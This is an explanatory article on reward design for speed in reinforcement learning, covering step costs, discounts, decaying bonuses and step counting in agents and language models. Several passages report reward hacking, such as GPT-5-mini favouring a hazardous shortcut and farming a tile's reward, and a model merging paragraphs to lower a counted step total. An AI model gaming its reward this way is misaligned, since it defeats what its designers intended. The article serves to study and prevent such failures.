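# Rewarding speed in reinforcement learning: time-decaying rewards and how step-dependent bonuses distort the objective

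## Rewards, episodes and what a time incentive is for

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely and other actions less likely, without anyone showing the agent the right action. Engineers have used these methods to train programs to play Go, control robots and solve mathematics problems in plain text.

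In many such tasks, the designer wants the agent to finish the job and to finish it soon. The usual way to encourage both is to include a *time incentive*, which is any part of the reward that depends on how many steps have passed, such as a small penalty on every step or a success bonus that shrinks with each step. The formula is easy to get wrong because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward under it, including behaviour the designer did not foresee.

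In Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, a small test environment, the agent starts at a random spot in a maze of four rooms connected by gaps in the walls, and it has to reach a green square. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: where the agent stands, which way it faces, and where the walls and the green square are. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the maze. The *policy*, which training changes, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given what the agent sees, it assigns a probability to each action, such as turning left or moving forward. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. A *step* is the unit of time used in the reward. In this maze a step is one action, but in other settings it can be a turn of conversation, a token of text or a second.

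What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the total reward of an episode. For an episode of $T$ steps with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ it is

$$G = \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discount and the return is the plain sum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.82 if it arrives on step 20 and for 0.40 if it arrives on step 90, so a discount already favours speed. (Many textbooks start the count one step later. That scales every return by the same factor and changes no comparison between policies.)

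The same method trains language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and the model itself as the policy. An episode is one attempt at a problem. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), it ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit, and a program called a verifier then checks the answer and supplies the reward. When the model works as an agent, searching or calling tools over several rounds, it is often more natural to treat a whole turn as one step. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each complete turn as one action, although the model still writes it token by token, and includes the time index and any remaining budget of turns or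 tokens in the state. The update usually compares attempts with one another. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the *group-relative advantage*, and training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely.

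None of this rewards speed unless the designer builds that in. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, an agent that finishes in 20 steps gets the same return as one that finishes in 90. Sun and van der Schaar make the same point about text, noting that with a discount factor of 1, a correct response of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct response of 300. This is a common way to reward language-model agents. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), tests inspect the state of the environment at the end of the episode and assign 0 or 1 regardless of the path taken. Comparing attempts within a group does not reward speed either. If eight attempts at a task all succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, even if one attempt was ten times as long as another.

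Steps do cost something, though: battery charge, a customer's waiting time, computing bills. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that research questions across text and images, gives wasted compute as the reason for adding behavioural penalties to the score for a correct answer, since long attempts can stall or repeat the same search. The reward in *RetroAgent* (2026), where a language model plans routes for synthesising a chemical, is positive only for a complete route, and it falls with the number of calls the agent makes to a prediction model. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adjusts a binary reward by step, in order "to encode a preference for early solutions". The Farama Foundation's maze has the plainest formula of the lot. Success pays

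$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

and failure pays 0. With a limit of 100 steps, arrival on step 20 earns 0.82 and arrival on step 90 earns 0.19.

### The intended ranking

The designer wants such a formula to rank fast success above slow success, and any success above failure. This *intended ranking* is the standard for judging every time incentive, and it is easy to check a formula against it by hand. The maze reward satisfies this ranking for single episodes. Its slowest success, on the last permitted step, still earns 0.10, while every failure earns 0.

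A reward that looks just as sensible can pass or fail the check depending on whether the agent can end the episode itself. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of reward design, describes a grid where the reward is +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Without a discount, arrival on step 20 returns $10 - 19 = -9$ and arrival on step 90 returns −79, so fast success beats slow success. An agent that wanders until a limit of 100 steps gets −100, which is worse than either. But if the agent can end the episode, stopping after one wasted move returns −1, which is better than any success later than step 12.

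The intended ranking orders finished episodes, but an agent chooses between policies, each with some chance of failure. Suppose a courier robot has 100 steps to deliver a parcel. Its short route takes 20 steps and succeeds 85% of the time, while its long route takes 35 steps and succeeds 98% of the time. A delivery by the short route ranks above a delivery by the long route, and both rank above a lost parcel, but this ranking doesn't determine which route the robot should learn. The long route delivers 13 more parcels per 100 trips on average, but each delivery takes 15 more steps. A hospital sending blood samples and a café sending lunch could reasonably choose different routes. The robot will learn whichever route has the higher expected return, so the numbers in the time incentive determine the trade-off even if the designer never considered it.

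### Learning sooner and finishing sooner

Designers add step-dependent rewards to help an agent learn a task in fewer attempts or to make the trained agent finish the task faster. These two purposes are easy to confuse. A reward of −1 per step can serve either purpose, but evidence that it shortens training does not show that it makes the trained agent faster, or vice versa.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of a step penalty on training. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 60 cells and can move left or right to reach a goal at the right end. It learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate, for each state and action, of the return that follows. The rewards compared were +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, −1 per step and 0 at the goal, and a combination of the goal reward and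 the step penalty, all with a discount factor of 0.95. The best policy under all of these rewards is to walk right, so fully trained agents would cross the corridor in the same number of steps, but the agents penalized for each step learned faster.

There are two reasons for this, neither related to hurrying. The first is exploration. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another until it reaches the goal by chance. With a step penalty, actions it has tried look slightly worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones. Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that the time to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal-only reward, but grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states under a step penalty. The second reason is that a step penalty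 widens the margin between the best action and the next best, which makes the best action easier to identify from noisy estimates. In the corridor, the margin was about 0.0024 under the goal-only reward and 0.0485 under the step penalty.

The size of the step penalty matters too. On a small grid with lava, Sowerby and colleagues replaced a standard reward (−0.04 per step, +1 at the goal, −1 for lava) with one computed by a linear program (−0.0223, +0.6119, −1). Both rewards have the same best policy. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times under the computed reward and 83,666 times under the standard one. These worlds are small enough to fit in a table, and the exploration effect depends on the agent starting with no prior knowledge. There is little reason to expect the same gain in a language model, which starts with a great deal.

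*Reward shaping* is extra reward meant to make a task easier to learn, a practice Ibrahim and colleagues trace to the training of animals. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is useful when the aim is to shorten training. It doesn't help when the aim is a quicker courier, because the best route stays the same. The two aims also need different measurements. To measure learning speed, the designer plots success against the number of training episodes. To measure how quickly the trained agent completes the task, the designer counts its steps and checks its success rate in the same table.

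### Two clocks for a shrinking bonus

The phrase "decaying bonus" has a similar double meaning, because the bonus can decay over the steps of an episode or over the course of training. Suppose it starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% at each tick of some clock, so that after $n$ ticks it is $0.1 \times 0.9^n$. If the clock counts steps within the episode, the bonus is about 0.012 at step 20 and returns to 0.1 when the next episode begins, so every episode has the same schedule. If the clock ticks once per thousand training episodes, then after 20,000 episodes the bonus is about 0.012 at every step of an episode, and it eventually becomes too small to matter.

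Only the bonus that decays within the episode is a time incentive. It stays in the objective permanently, so any distortion it causes will remain in the finished agent. A bonus that fades over training is a temporary aid, often used to encourage early exploration, and by the end the agent is learning from the task reward alone. It may still leave habits behind if the agent has stopped trying alternatives by the time the bonus disappears. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) saw something similar in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where language models trained on small grid worlds settled into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered the safer ones. Their rewards did not fade, so the comparison is only suggestive.

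### How the incentive can fail

The designer of the courier wants parcels to arrive promptly and intact, but the reward measures this only indirectly, through quantities such as the step count that usually go along with it. Such a reward is called a *proxy reward*, and *reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the intended outcome gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, a short path runs through a hazardous region, and all four models they tested without further training preferred it, with or without a supervisor present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the reward it could observe and 13.39 on the hidden score that reflects safety. Odd behaviour does not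 always increase the observed reward. On a race track in the same suite, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile to collect the tile's reward, and it received less observed reward than a model that drove proper laps.

Time incentives go wrong in a few recurring ways. Positive rewards on each step cause *delay*, because the agent stops collecting them when it finishes. When Sowerby and colleagues gave every cell of their corridor its own reward, the intermediate values all came out negative, which kept those cells from being more attractive than the goal. Penalties on each step can cause *quitting*, because a quick failure can score better than a real attempt. The reward in *Long-MDR* includes a penalty for unsuccessful attempts that stop after very few tool calls. The courier is *rushing* if a strong incentive moves it from the 98% route to the 85% route even though its owner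 cares more about getting the parcels than about saving time. An agent can also *game the count* if the reward counts turns, by packing more text and tool calls into each turn, which lowers the count without shortening the customer's wait.

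## Choosing the form of the incentive and the clock it runs on

Suppose the courier robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel and nothing for a lost one, and its designer now wants it to hurry. The four common ways to do this give quite different rewards for the same trip. The table keeps the limit of 100 steps and shows the robot's reward for delivering by the short route (20 steps), by the long route (35 steps) and on the last permitted step, and for reaching the limit with the parcel undelivered. Only the discount row uses a discount factor below 1.

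| Form | Return for success on step $T$ | 20 steps | 35 steps | 100 steps | Failure at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.01 | $1 - 0.01\,T$ | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | −1 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | $0.99^T$ | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Decaying completion reward | $1 - 0.9\,T/100$ | 0.82 | 0.685 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Efficiency factor | $1 \times (1 - 0.3\,T/100)$ | 0.94 | 0.895 | 0.70 | 0 |

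Every row preserves the intended ranking. The 15 extra steps of the long route take off 0.15 under the step cost and only 0.045 under the efficiency factor, but a designer can change that gap by adjusting the constants. The more fundamental differences are in how the penalty for a step changes over an attempt and in how failures are treated.

### What each form charges for a step

A step penalty subtracts the same amount on every step, in failed attempts as well as successful ones. According to the *Reward Function* page for MiniHack, a toolkit for building small dungeon tasks, the default reward is +1 for reaching the staircase down and 0 for dying, and the designer can add a constant step penalty.

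Because the step penalty also applies to failures, an early failure can score higher than a late success, as in the grid with +10 at the goal. At 0.01 per step this can't happen within the courier's limit, but at 0.02 any delivery after step 51 earns less than stopping after one step. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models to make fewer tool calls, multiplies the reward by a factor instead, because an additive step penalty does not guarantee that every failure scores below every success.

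A discount factor of 0.99 takes 1% off the remaining value of a success with each further step. For a success worth 1, that is about 0.008 near step 20 and 0.004 near step 100, so the pressure to finish quickly fades as the attempt goes on. A failure worth 0 stays at 0. But the discount applies to every reward in the episode, including those the designer wasn't thinking about. If dropping the parcel gives a reward of −1, a drop on step 20 counts as −0.82 and a drop on step 100 as −0.37, so a robot that is bound to drop the parcel gets a higher return by dropping it late.

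*GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, includes a clean test of what a discount does. The model has to guess a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the hidden number is larger or smaller, so the best strategy is to halve the range each time. *GEM* reports training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with different discount factors. Smaller factors led to fewer turns and moved the average towards $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$, which the paper gives as the optimum. Counted exactly, halving takes 4.86 guesses on average and never more than six. The task suits a time incentive because the fastest strategy is also perfectly reliable.

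The same experiment isn't possible with every training algorithm. *GEM* notes that the incentive from a discount is incompatible with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that computes group-relative advantages. GRPO gives a whole attempt a single advantage, so the discount has no earlier and later rewards to act on. Researchers who use GRPO have often tuned the maximum number of turns instead.

Another way to avoid the problem is to put the decay into the completion reward. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025), on agents that operate a phone, multiplies the reward for successful attempts by $e^{-\lambda T}$, clipped between a minimum and a maximum. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the unclipped factor is almost exactly a discount of 0.99 per step. Successful attempts of different lengths earn different rewards, so a group in which every attempt succeeds still provides a learning signal. The clipping limits the pressure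 to finish quickly. If the minimum were 0.5, the factor would reach it at about step 70, and every slower success would earn the same reward.

The maze reward for success in the Farama Foundation's MiniGrid library is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), so it falls linearly. With a limit of 100, each step reduces the reward by 0.009. If the constant were 1 instead of 0.9, success on the last step would give the same reward as failure. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 to give a struggling agent more time cuts the reduction to 0.0045 per step, which halves the incentive to hurry even though the formula is unchanged.

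An efficiency factor multiplies the task score, so it differs from a decaying completion reward only when the task allows partial success. Suppose the courier scores 1 for handing over the parcel and 0.5 for leaving it with a neighbour. Under the factor in the table, leaving it with a neighbour earns at most 0.5, however fast the courier is, while the slowest proper delivery earns 0.70. If a speed bonus were added to the score instead, the designer would have to check separately that it couldn't make up the 0.5 difference.

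Designers can shape the factor to penalize delay more heavily at some points than at others. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents (2026)* gives a correct answer a reward of 2, times a multiplier that depends on the fraction of the permitted turns used. The multiplier falls linearly over the first half of the turns, then along a steeper quadratic curve until it reaches a floor. If it were 0.8 at the halfway point, it would be 0.9 after a quarter of the turns and 0.2 after three quarters. The model therefore loses little reward for exploring early but much more for coming close to the limit. The floor ensures that a correct answer earns some reward even on the last turn. The choice of curve can matter a good deal. *InftyThink+ (2026)* settled on a quadratic decay after a linear one ended in a sharp collapse in performance.

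All of these formulas charge an easy task and a hard task on the same scale. Ye and colleagues instead estimate before training how many tool calls each task needs, and measure an attempt's cost $u$ in multiples of that budget. Their reward is

$$\text{delivered value} \times \left[\,1 + 0.5\,\tanh\big(k(1-u)\big)\right],$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and $k$ sets its steepness. With $k = 1$, a correct answer that takes five well-used calls earns 1.23 on a task with a budget of ten and 0.71 on a task with a budget of three. The factor always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A failed attempt can earn partial credit for the evidence it found, but the method caps that credit so that the total stays below 0.5. Every success therefore beats every failure, whatever the number of calls.

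The budget also stays fixed during training. Some methods instead compare each attempt with the shortest correct attempt in its group, and that target moves as the model changes. But a fixed budget has to be roughly right. Ye and colleagues argue that an error in the budget changes the strength of the pressure but never its direction, because fewer calls always reduce the penalty if the attempt gathers the same evidence.

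### One rule, two opposite incentives

A time incentive can also depend on what the training code does with the numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a language-model agent that answers research questions by searching and reading the web, with an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. If a correct attempt has $T$ steps and an outcome reward $r$, the reward of step $i$ is

$$r \times \gamma^{\,T-i}.$$

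The last step gets the full $r$, the one before it gets $\gamma r$, and so on back to the start.

Moonshot AI trained the model mainly with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to a weight, usually the return from that action onwards. If the formula supplies this weight, the weight is an ordinary discounted return, because the outcome arrives $T - i$ steps after step $i$. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action gets a weight of 0.66 in a 5-step attempt and 0.14 in a 20-step attempt, so training strengthens the opening moves of short attempts much more than those of long ones. This reading fits Moonshot AI's explanation that the shorter of two correct attempts earns more for its initial actions.

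A programmer might instead take "the reward of step $i$" literally and pass the numbers to a library that adds up rewards to get the return. The sum is 4.1 for the 5-step attempt and 8.8 for the 20-step attempt. The slower success now gets more than twice the return because the formula gives a bonus on every step. If the library also applies its own discount of 0.9, the return is $T \times 0.9^T$, which is highest at nine or ten steps, so an agent that could finish in five would increase its return by taking extra steps.

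Both mistakes are easy to catch by computing the return of a short and a long successful episode by hand, using the training run's code and not just the published formula.

Moonshot AI applies the decay to correct attempts only. This matters if failures earn a negative reward, because a decay would shrink the penalty on the early actions of a long failure and so favor slow failures over quick ones. *IterResearch (2025)*, also on research agents, avoids this by giving wrong answers a reward of 0 and discounting a final reward of 1 for correct ones. Its stated aim is to reward an answer found in 5 well-chosen steps more than the same answer found in 20 unfocused ones.

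### Why a step cost can be easier to learn from

In the 60-cell corridor, the step cost gave a wider margin between the best and second-best actions than the goal reward did. A short calculation gives the figures that Sowerby and colleagues report, and it also shows a weakness of relying on a discount.

At the left end of the corridor the goal is 59 moves away, and a move to the left wastes one step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal reward of 1 is worth $0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$ from there. Wasting a step delays the reward and reduces its value by 5%, or 0.0024. With a step cost of 1 instead, wasting a step adds one more step cost at the end of the walk, which lowers the return by 0.0485 after discounting. With both the goal reward and the step cost, a wasted step lowers the return by the sum of these two losses, 0.0509.

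Under a discounted goal reward, the agent has the least to gain from a correct move when it is furthest from the goal. Lowering the discount factor to make the agent hurry makes this worse. At 0.9, the margin at the left end is about 0.0002 for the goal reward and 0.002 for the step cost. Sowerby and colleagues ask how far the discount factor could fall before the margin drops below 0.01. With the step cost, it could fall to about 0.925. With the goal reward alone, the margin is already below 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.95.

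Much of this advantage, however, comes from the size of the cost. A step cost of 0.05 instead of 1 would give a margin of 0.0024, exactly the same as the goal reward. The comparison keeps every reward between −1 and 1, and a step cost can produce a larger margin within those limits because it applies repeatedly. But when all estimates start at zero, even a small cost produces the exploration effect that Koenig and Simmons analysed.

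### The agent has to see the clock

A reward that depends on elapsed time makes that time part of the state. In the four-room maze, an agent three moves from the green square earns 0.928 if it has used 5 steps and 0.118 if it has used 95. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains that a MiniGrid agent by default observes an image, the direction it faces and a text instruction, but no step count. The agent therefore can't tell the two situations apart, and any estimate of the return from that image has to average over early and late arrivals.

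Sometimes this only adds noise to training, because walking straight to the square is the best plan at any time. It changes the best plan when the agent can trade safety for speed. Suppose the courier can save one step by taking a 3% risk of losing the parcel. Under the straight-line reward, a delivery around step 20 is worth 0.82, and saving a step adds about 1% to that, so the risk isn't worth taking. Around step 90, a delivery is worth 0.19 and saving a step adds nearly 5%, so the same risk is worth taking. The courier can't learn to act differently in the two cases without a clock.

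A step penalty or a discount doesn't create this problem by itself. Penalties already incurred are the same whatever the robot does next, and a discount shrinks the value of every remaining option by the same proportion. A time limit brings the problem back under any form of incentive, because a plan that needs 35 more steps is worthless when only 20 remain.

For this second case, where episodes really do end after a fixed number of steps, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's input should include the remaining time. Without it, situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, so it gets conflicting evidence about how much each one is worth. Their argument also allows for rewards that change with time.

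Their simplest example has two positions. The agent starts in the first, where it can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second position and receives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can see the remaining time can learn this plan. Without that information, the best available policy is never to jump.

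In a second example, an agent without a clock overvalues cells from which it can't reach a goal in time. The agent moves on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent trained by Q-learning with a clock heads for the nearest goal when it has time and otherwise stays put. Without a clock, it always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there. Q-learning estimates the value of a cell partly from the values of its neighbours, so the goals also raise the estimates for cells that are too far away. The formula that Pardo and colleagues derive gives a cell four moves from the larger goal an estimated value of about 12, although no agent starting there can reach that goal in three steps.

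In a third example, a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking raises this to 80% but brings a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. The agent with a clock learned to choose between waiting and overtaking based on its position and the time left. The agent without a clock settled on one of several worse strategies, depending on the random seed.

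Pardo and colleagues then gave the remaining time, as a single extra input, to agents learning 19 simulated control tasks such as walking and hopping. They used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with ten random seeds per task. On several tasks, the agents given the time performed better and trained more steadily. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary agents often did as well at first but then stopped improving. As they got better, they survived until the time limit more often, which exposed them to more of the conflicting evidence. With no discount, the ordinary agents' performance often collapsed.

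The clock matters less when time limits are so long that the agent rarely reaches them, or when its observations reveal roughly how much time has passed. A language model that reads its whole conversation can, at least in principle, count the turns. REINFORCE avoids the leak described above because it uses complete returns instead of estimates from neighbouring states, but an agent trained with it still can't learn to jump at the last moment without knowing when that is. Adding the clock to the agent's input is easy, and Ren and colleagues do so for their language-model agents.

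A visible clock has a drawback if the time limit is only a convenience for training. In one simulated task, a one-legged robot is rewarded for hopping forward. With a clock and episodes of 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which would be no use in a task with no limit. For tasks of that kind, Pardo and colleagues leave the clock out. When an episode is cut off, the algorithm adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed if the episode had continued. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot kept hopping for at least a million steps. A reward such as MiniGrid's makes it difficult to separate the training limit from the task, because the limit is part of the formula for the success reward.

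### Counting the same time twice

Many training libraries apply a discount factor by default, so a designer who adds a decaying completion reward has two time incentives. A delivery on step 35 earns 0.685 under the straight-line reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that becomes $0.685 \times 0.99^{35} \approx 0.48$. The return for a delivery on step 20 falls from 0.82 to 0.67, so the gap between the short and the long route grows from 0.135 to 0.19. For a delivery on step 100, the return is under 0.04, which could easily be too small for an agent to distinguish from a failure.

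Under the combination, the courier robot trains on a larger penalty per step than its designer chose. Checking only the ranking of outcomes won't reveal this, because fast success still ranks above slow success, and success above failure.

MushroomRL, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, removes the decay from MiniGrid tasks by replacing any positive reward with 1. A comment in *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env* explains that MiniGrid already discounts by time steps, whereas the library needs raw rewards. The library's default discount factor is 0.99. Two researchers can therefore report training on the same maze with the same discount factor while their agents face different time pressure. Papers that use a decaying reward should give the discount factor and the step limit along with the formula.

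Designers sometimes deliberately keep both the discount and the explicit speed incentive, because discounting also makes long sums of reward less noisy. They can then calculate the combined reward for a few completion times and use those numbers to choose the constants.

### What counts as a step

All of these formulas use a count, and the agent often has some control over what gets counted. MiniHack has two clocks, agent steps and game time, because some steps, such as walking into a wall, don't advance the game. A penalty per unit of game time would miss those steps. The default settings instead subtract 0.01 for each of them and nothing for an ordinary step.

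The gap is larger when the agent decides how long an action lasts. In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to guide a simulated space shuttle through re-entry. At each decision the agent chose a short flight path and how long to follow it, from 2 to 30 seconds. The discount applied once per decision, however long the agent followed the path. If the only reward is a positive one at the end, each extra decision discounts that reward once more. The agent can therefore raise its return by choosing fewer paths and following each for longer, even if the shuttle arrives no sooner.

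The size of this effect depends strongly on the discount factor. Consider a flight of 1,200 seconds, which takes 600 decisions of 2 seconds or 40 decisions of 30 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a final reward of 1 would count as 0.002 with the short decisions and 0.67 with the long ones. Williams and colleagues used 0.9999, which gives 0.94 and 0.996. Their trained agent tended to choose long actions, except when making fine adjustments near the end. They used the same discount factor in every run they compared, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that preference came from discounting. They welcomed the preference, because longer actions carry the agent further through the possible states and help it explore. If the aim is to arrive early, the discount should depend on seconds elapsed, which removes the advantage of making fewer decisions.

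Language models can also change the size of a step. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted models to solve mathematics problems in fewer reasoning steps, counting each paragraph as a step. Their method, Step Pruner, samples four answers to each question and finds the correct one with the fewest paragraphs. A correct answer earns 1, minus 0.01 for each paragraph beyond that minimum. A wrong answer also loses reward for surplus paragraphs but gains none for being short.

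Early in training, the model dropped redundant steps and its answers got shorter. Later it began to merge several steps into one paragraph. The number of paragraphs levelled off while each paragraph grew, and the total length stopped falling. The researchers therefore tracked the total number of tokens, which the reward did not count, and stopped training once it no longer fell. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,353 tokens at 92.0% accuracy, compared with 4,053 tokens and 91.8% before training.

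With a stronger penalty of 0.1 per paragraph, the model learned sooner to combine steps instead of removing them, and its final answers were longer than under the weaker penalties. At that strength, a correct answer with eleven surplus paragraphs also receives a lower reward than a short wrong one, although accuracy on MATH500 stayed high.

Wu and colleagues checked that paragraphs track reasoning steps. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5, count the steps in 2,000 answers from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs. The instructions to Gemini mentioned how paragraphs were separated and told it to count even short ones, which probably raised the figure. More importantly, the answers came from the model before training rewarded it for merging steps into fewer paragraphs, so we can't tell from this correlation whether paragraphs still track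 steps after training.

Counting tokens closes this loophole, since merging two paragraphs saves almost none. But when the penalty was applied to tokens instead of paragraphs, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 64.2%, at an average of 598 tokens. The token penalty was probably also stronger. At 0.001 per token, it subtracted 0.05 for a 50-token paragraph, five times the paragraph penalty. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the stronger penalty and not from the choice of unit.

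In some settings, merging two calls reduces computation as well as the number of calls, because each tool result stays in the conversation and the model has to process it again on every later turn. Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts at long tool-use tasks and found that 82.8% contained at least one call that the model could have deleted or merged with its neighbour. They also found that the raw count misses other kinds of waste, so they count a repeated call double and add half a budget to the total when the model misses half of the evidence a task requires. A model that skips the research and guesses correctly therefore gets no credit for the calls it saved.

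## When a shrinking bonus still pays for delay

A designer who would rather reward the agent than punish it may try to encourage speed by giving a bonus on every step and shrinking it as the episode goes on. If the reward for finishing is fixed, this encourages the agent to delay. Success ends the episode, so an agent that finishes early gives up bonuses it could have collected by continuing.

### The delay test

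Suppose step $t$ pays a bonus $b(t)$, and success on step $T$ also pays a completion reward $R(T)$. Without a discount, an agent that finishes on step $T$ gets the return

$$G(T) = b(1) + b(2) + \dots + b(T) + R(T).$$

If it finishes one step later, it collects one more bonus, $b(T+1)$, and receives $R(T+1)$ in place of $R(T)$. Finishing sooner is therefore better only when

$$R(T) - R(T+1) > b(T+1).$$

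The left side is the amount the completion reward loses over one step of delay, and the right side is the bonus the agent receives for that step. With a fixed completion reward the left side is zero, so any positive bonus fails the test, however fast it shrinks. Faster decay reduces the gain from waiting, but the gain stays positive.

For example, suppose the first step gives a reward of 1, each later step gives 10% less than the one before, so that $b(t) = 0.9^{\,t-1}$, and success gives 5. The table shows the return for finishing at various times and for not finishing within a 100-step limit.

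| Discount factor | Step 5 | Step 20 | Step 29 | Step 100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 9.1 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.1 |

Without a discount, a slower success always returns more than a faster one, so the best plan is to finish on the last permitted step. Never finishing returns almost 10, which is more than any success in the first six steps returns. The designer could make every success beat every failure by raising the completion reward above 9. But slow success would still beat fast success, because a fixed reward adds the same amount to both.

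A discount weakens the incentive to stall but may not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting a step reduces the value of the completion reward by about 1%, or 0.05. The bonus stays above that amount up to step 29, so the best plan is to stall until then and finish. Finishing at once would be the best plan only if the completion reward were about 90 or more, because 1% of it has to exceed the second step's bonus of 0.9.

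A completion reward that falls over time can pass the test if it falls fast enough. The maze reward from the earlier sections loses 0.009 per step when the limit is 100 steps. Suppose a designer adds the small bonus from the earlier decay example, $0.1 \times 0.9^{\,t}$ on step $t$. The bonus is larger than 0.009 through step 22, so an agent that could reach the green square in five steps gets its highest return by arriving on step 22. The designer could make the completion reward fall faster to outweigh the bonus, but dropping the bonus is simpler, because otherwise the two largely cancel in successful episodes while failed episodes keep their bonuses.

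This problem can arise even when the bonus doesn't shrink. Kimi-Researcher's rule, read literally, fails the same test because each extra step adds a positive amount to the sum. Rewarding every step suits tasks where the aim is to last longer, such as keeping a one-legged robot hopping, but it works against tasks the agent is supposed to finish.

### Paying for progress

A decaying bonus can reward speed if the agent earns it for progress that it can make only once. Suppose the courier's route has 20 checkpoints, and reaching a checkpoint for the first time on step $t$ earns a bonus of $0.9^{\,t-1}$. A courier that reaches a new checkpoint on every step collects 8.8 in bonuses. One that needs two steps for each checkpoint collects 4.7, and one that stands still collects nothing. The decay is the same as before, but waiting now earns no bonus and shrinks every remaining one by delaying it.

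Without the condition "for the first time", the agent could collect a checkpoint's bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth across it, and the bonus would again reward time spent. Agents have exploited similar loopholes by riding a simulated bicycle in circles and looping a racing boat for points. The completion reward also has to be large enough. With a completion reward of 5, a courier that rushes through 19 checkpoints and then loses the parcel earns 8.6, while one that takes five steps per checkpoint and delivers the parcel on step 100 earns only 6.6. Raising the completion reward to 10 is enough in this case to make the successful delivery earn more, as intended.

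Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, use a reward of this kind. Their agent controls the throttle and brake of a simulated car on a straight 150-metre route, behind two cars that brake periodically. On step $t$ it receives

$$\left(3 + 2\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{\max}}\right)\right) v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is how much closer the car came to the end of the route during that step and $t_{\max}$ is the time limit. A metre is worth almost 5 at the start and just over 3 near the limit, and a stationary car earns nothing. Finishing pays a separate fixed reward, and a collision or a timeout brings a fixed penalty.

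Under this formula, without a discount, a pause of $k$ steps with $d$ metres still to drive lowers the return by $2dk/t_{\max}$, assuming the car then drives as it would have without the pause. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a pause of 100 steps lowers the return by 20 if 100 metres remain but by only 2 if 10 metres remain, so there is almost no time pressure near the finish. The loss is the same whether the car waits for no reason or because the driver ahead has braked, so a prudent driver loses reward too.

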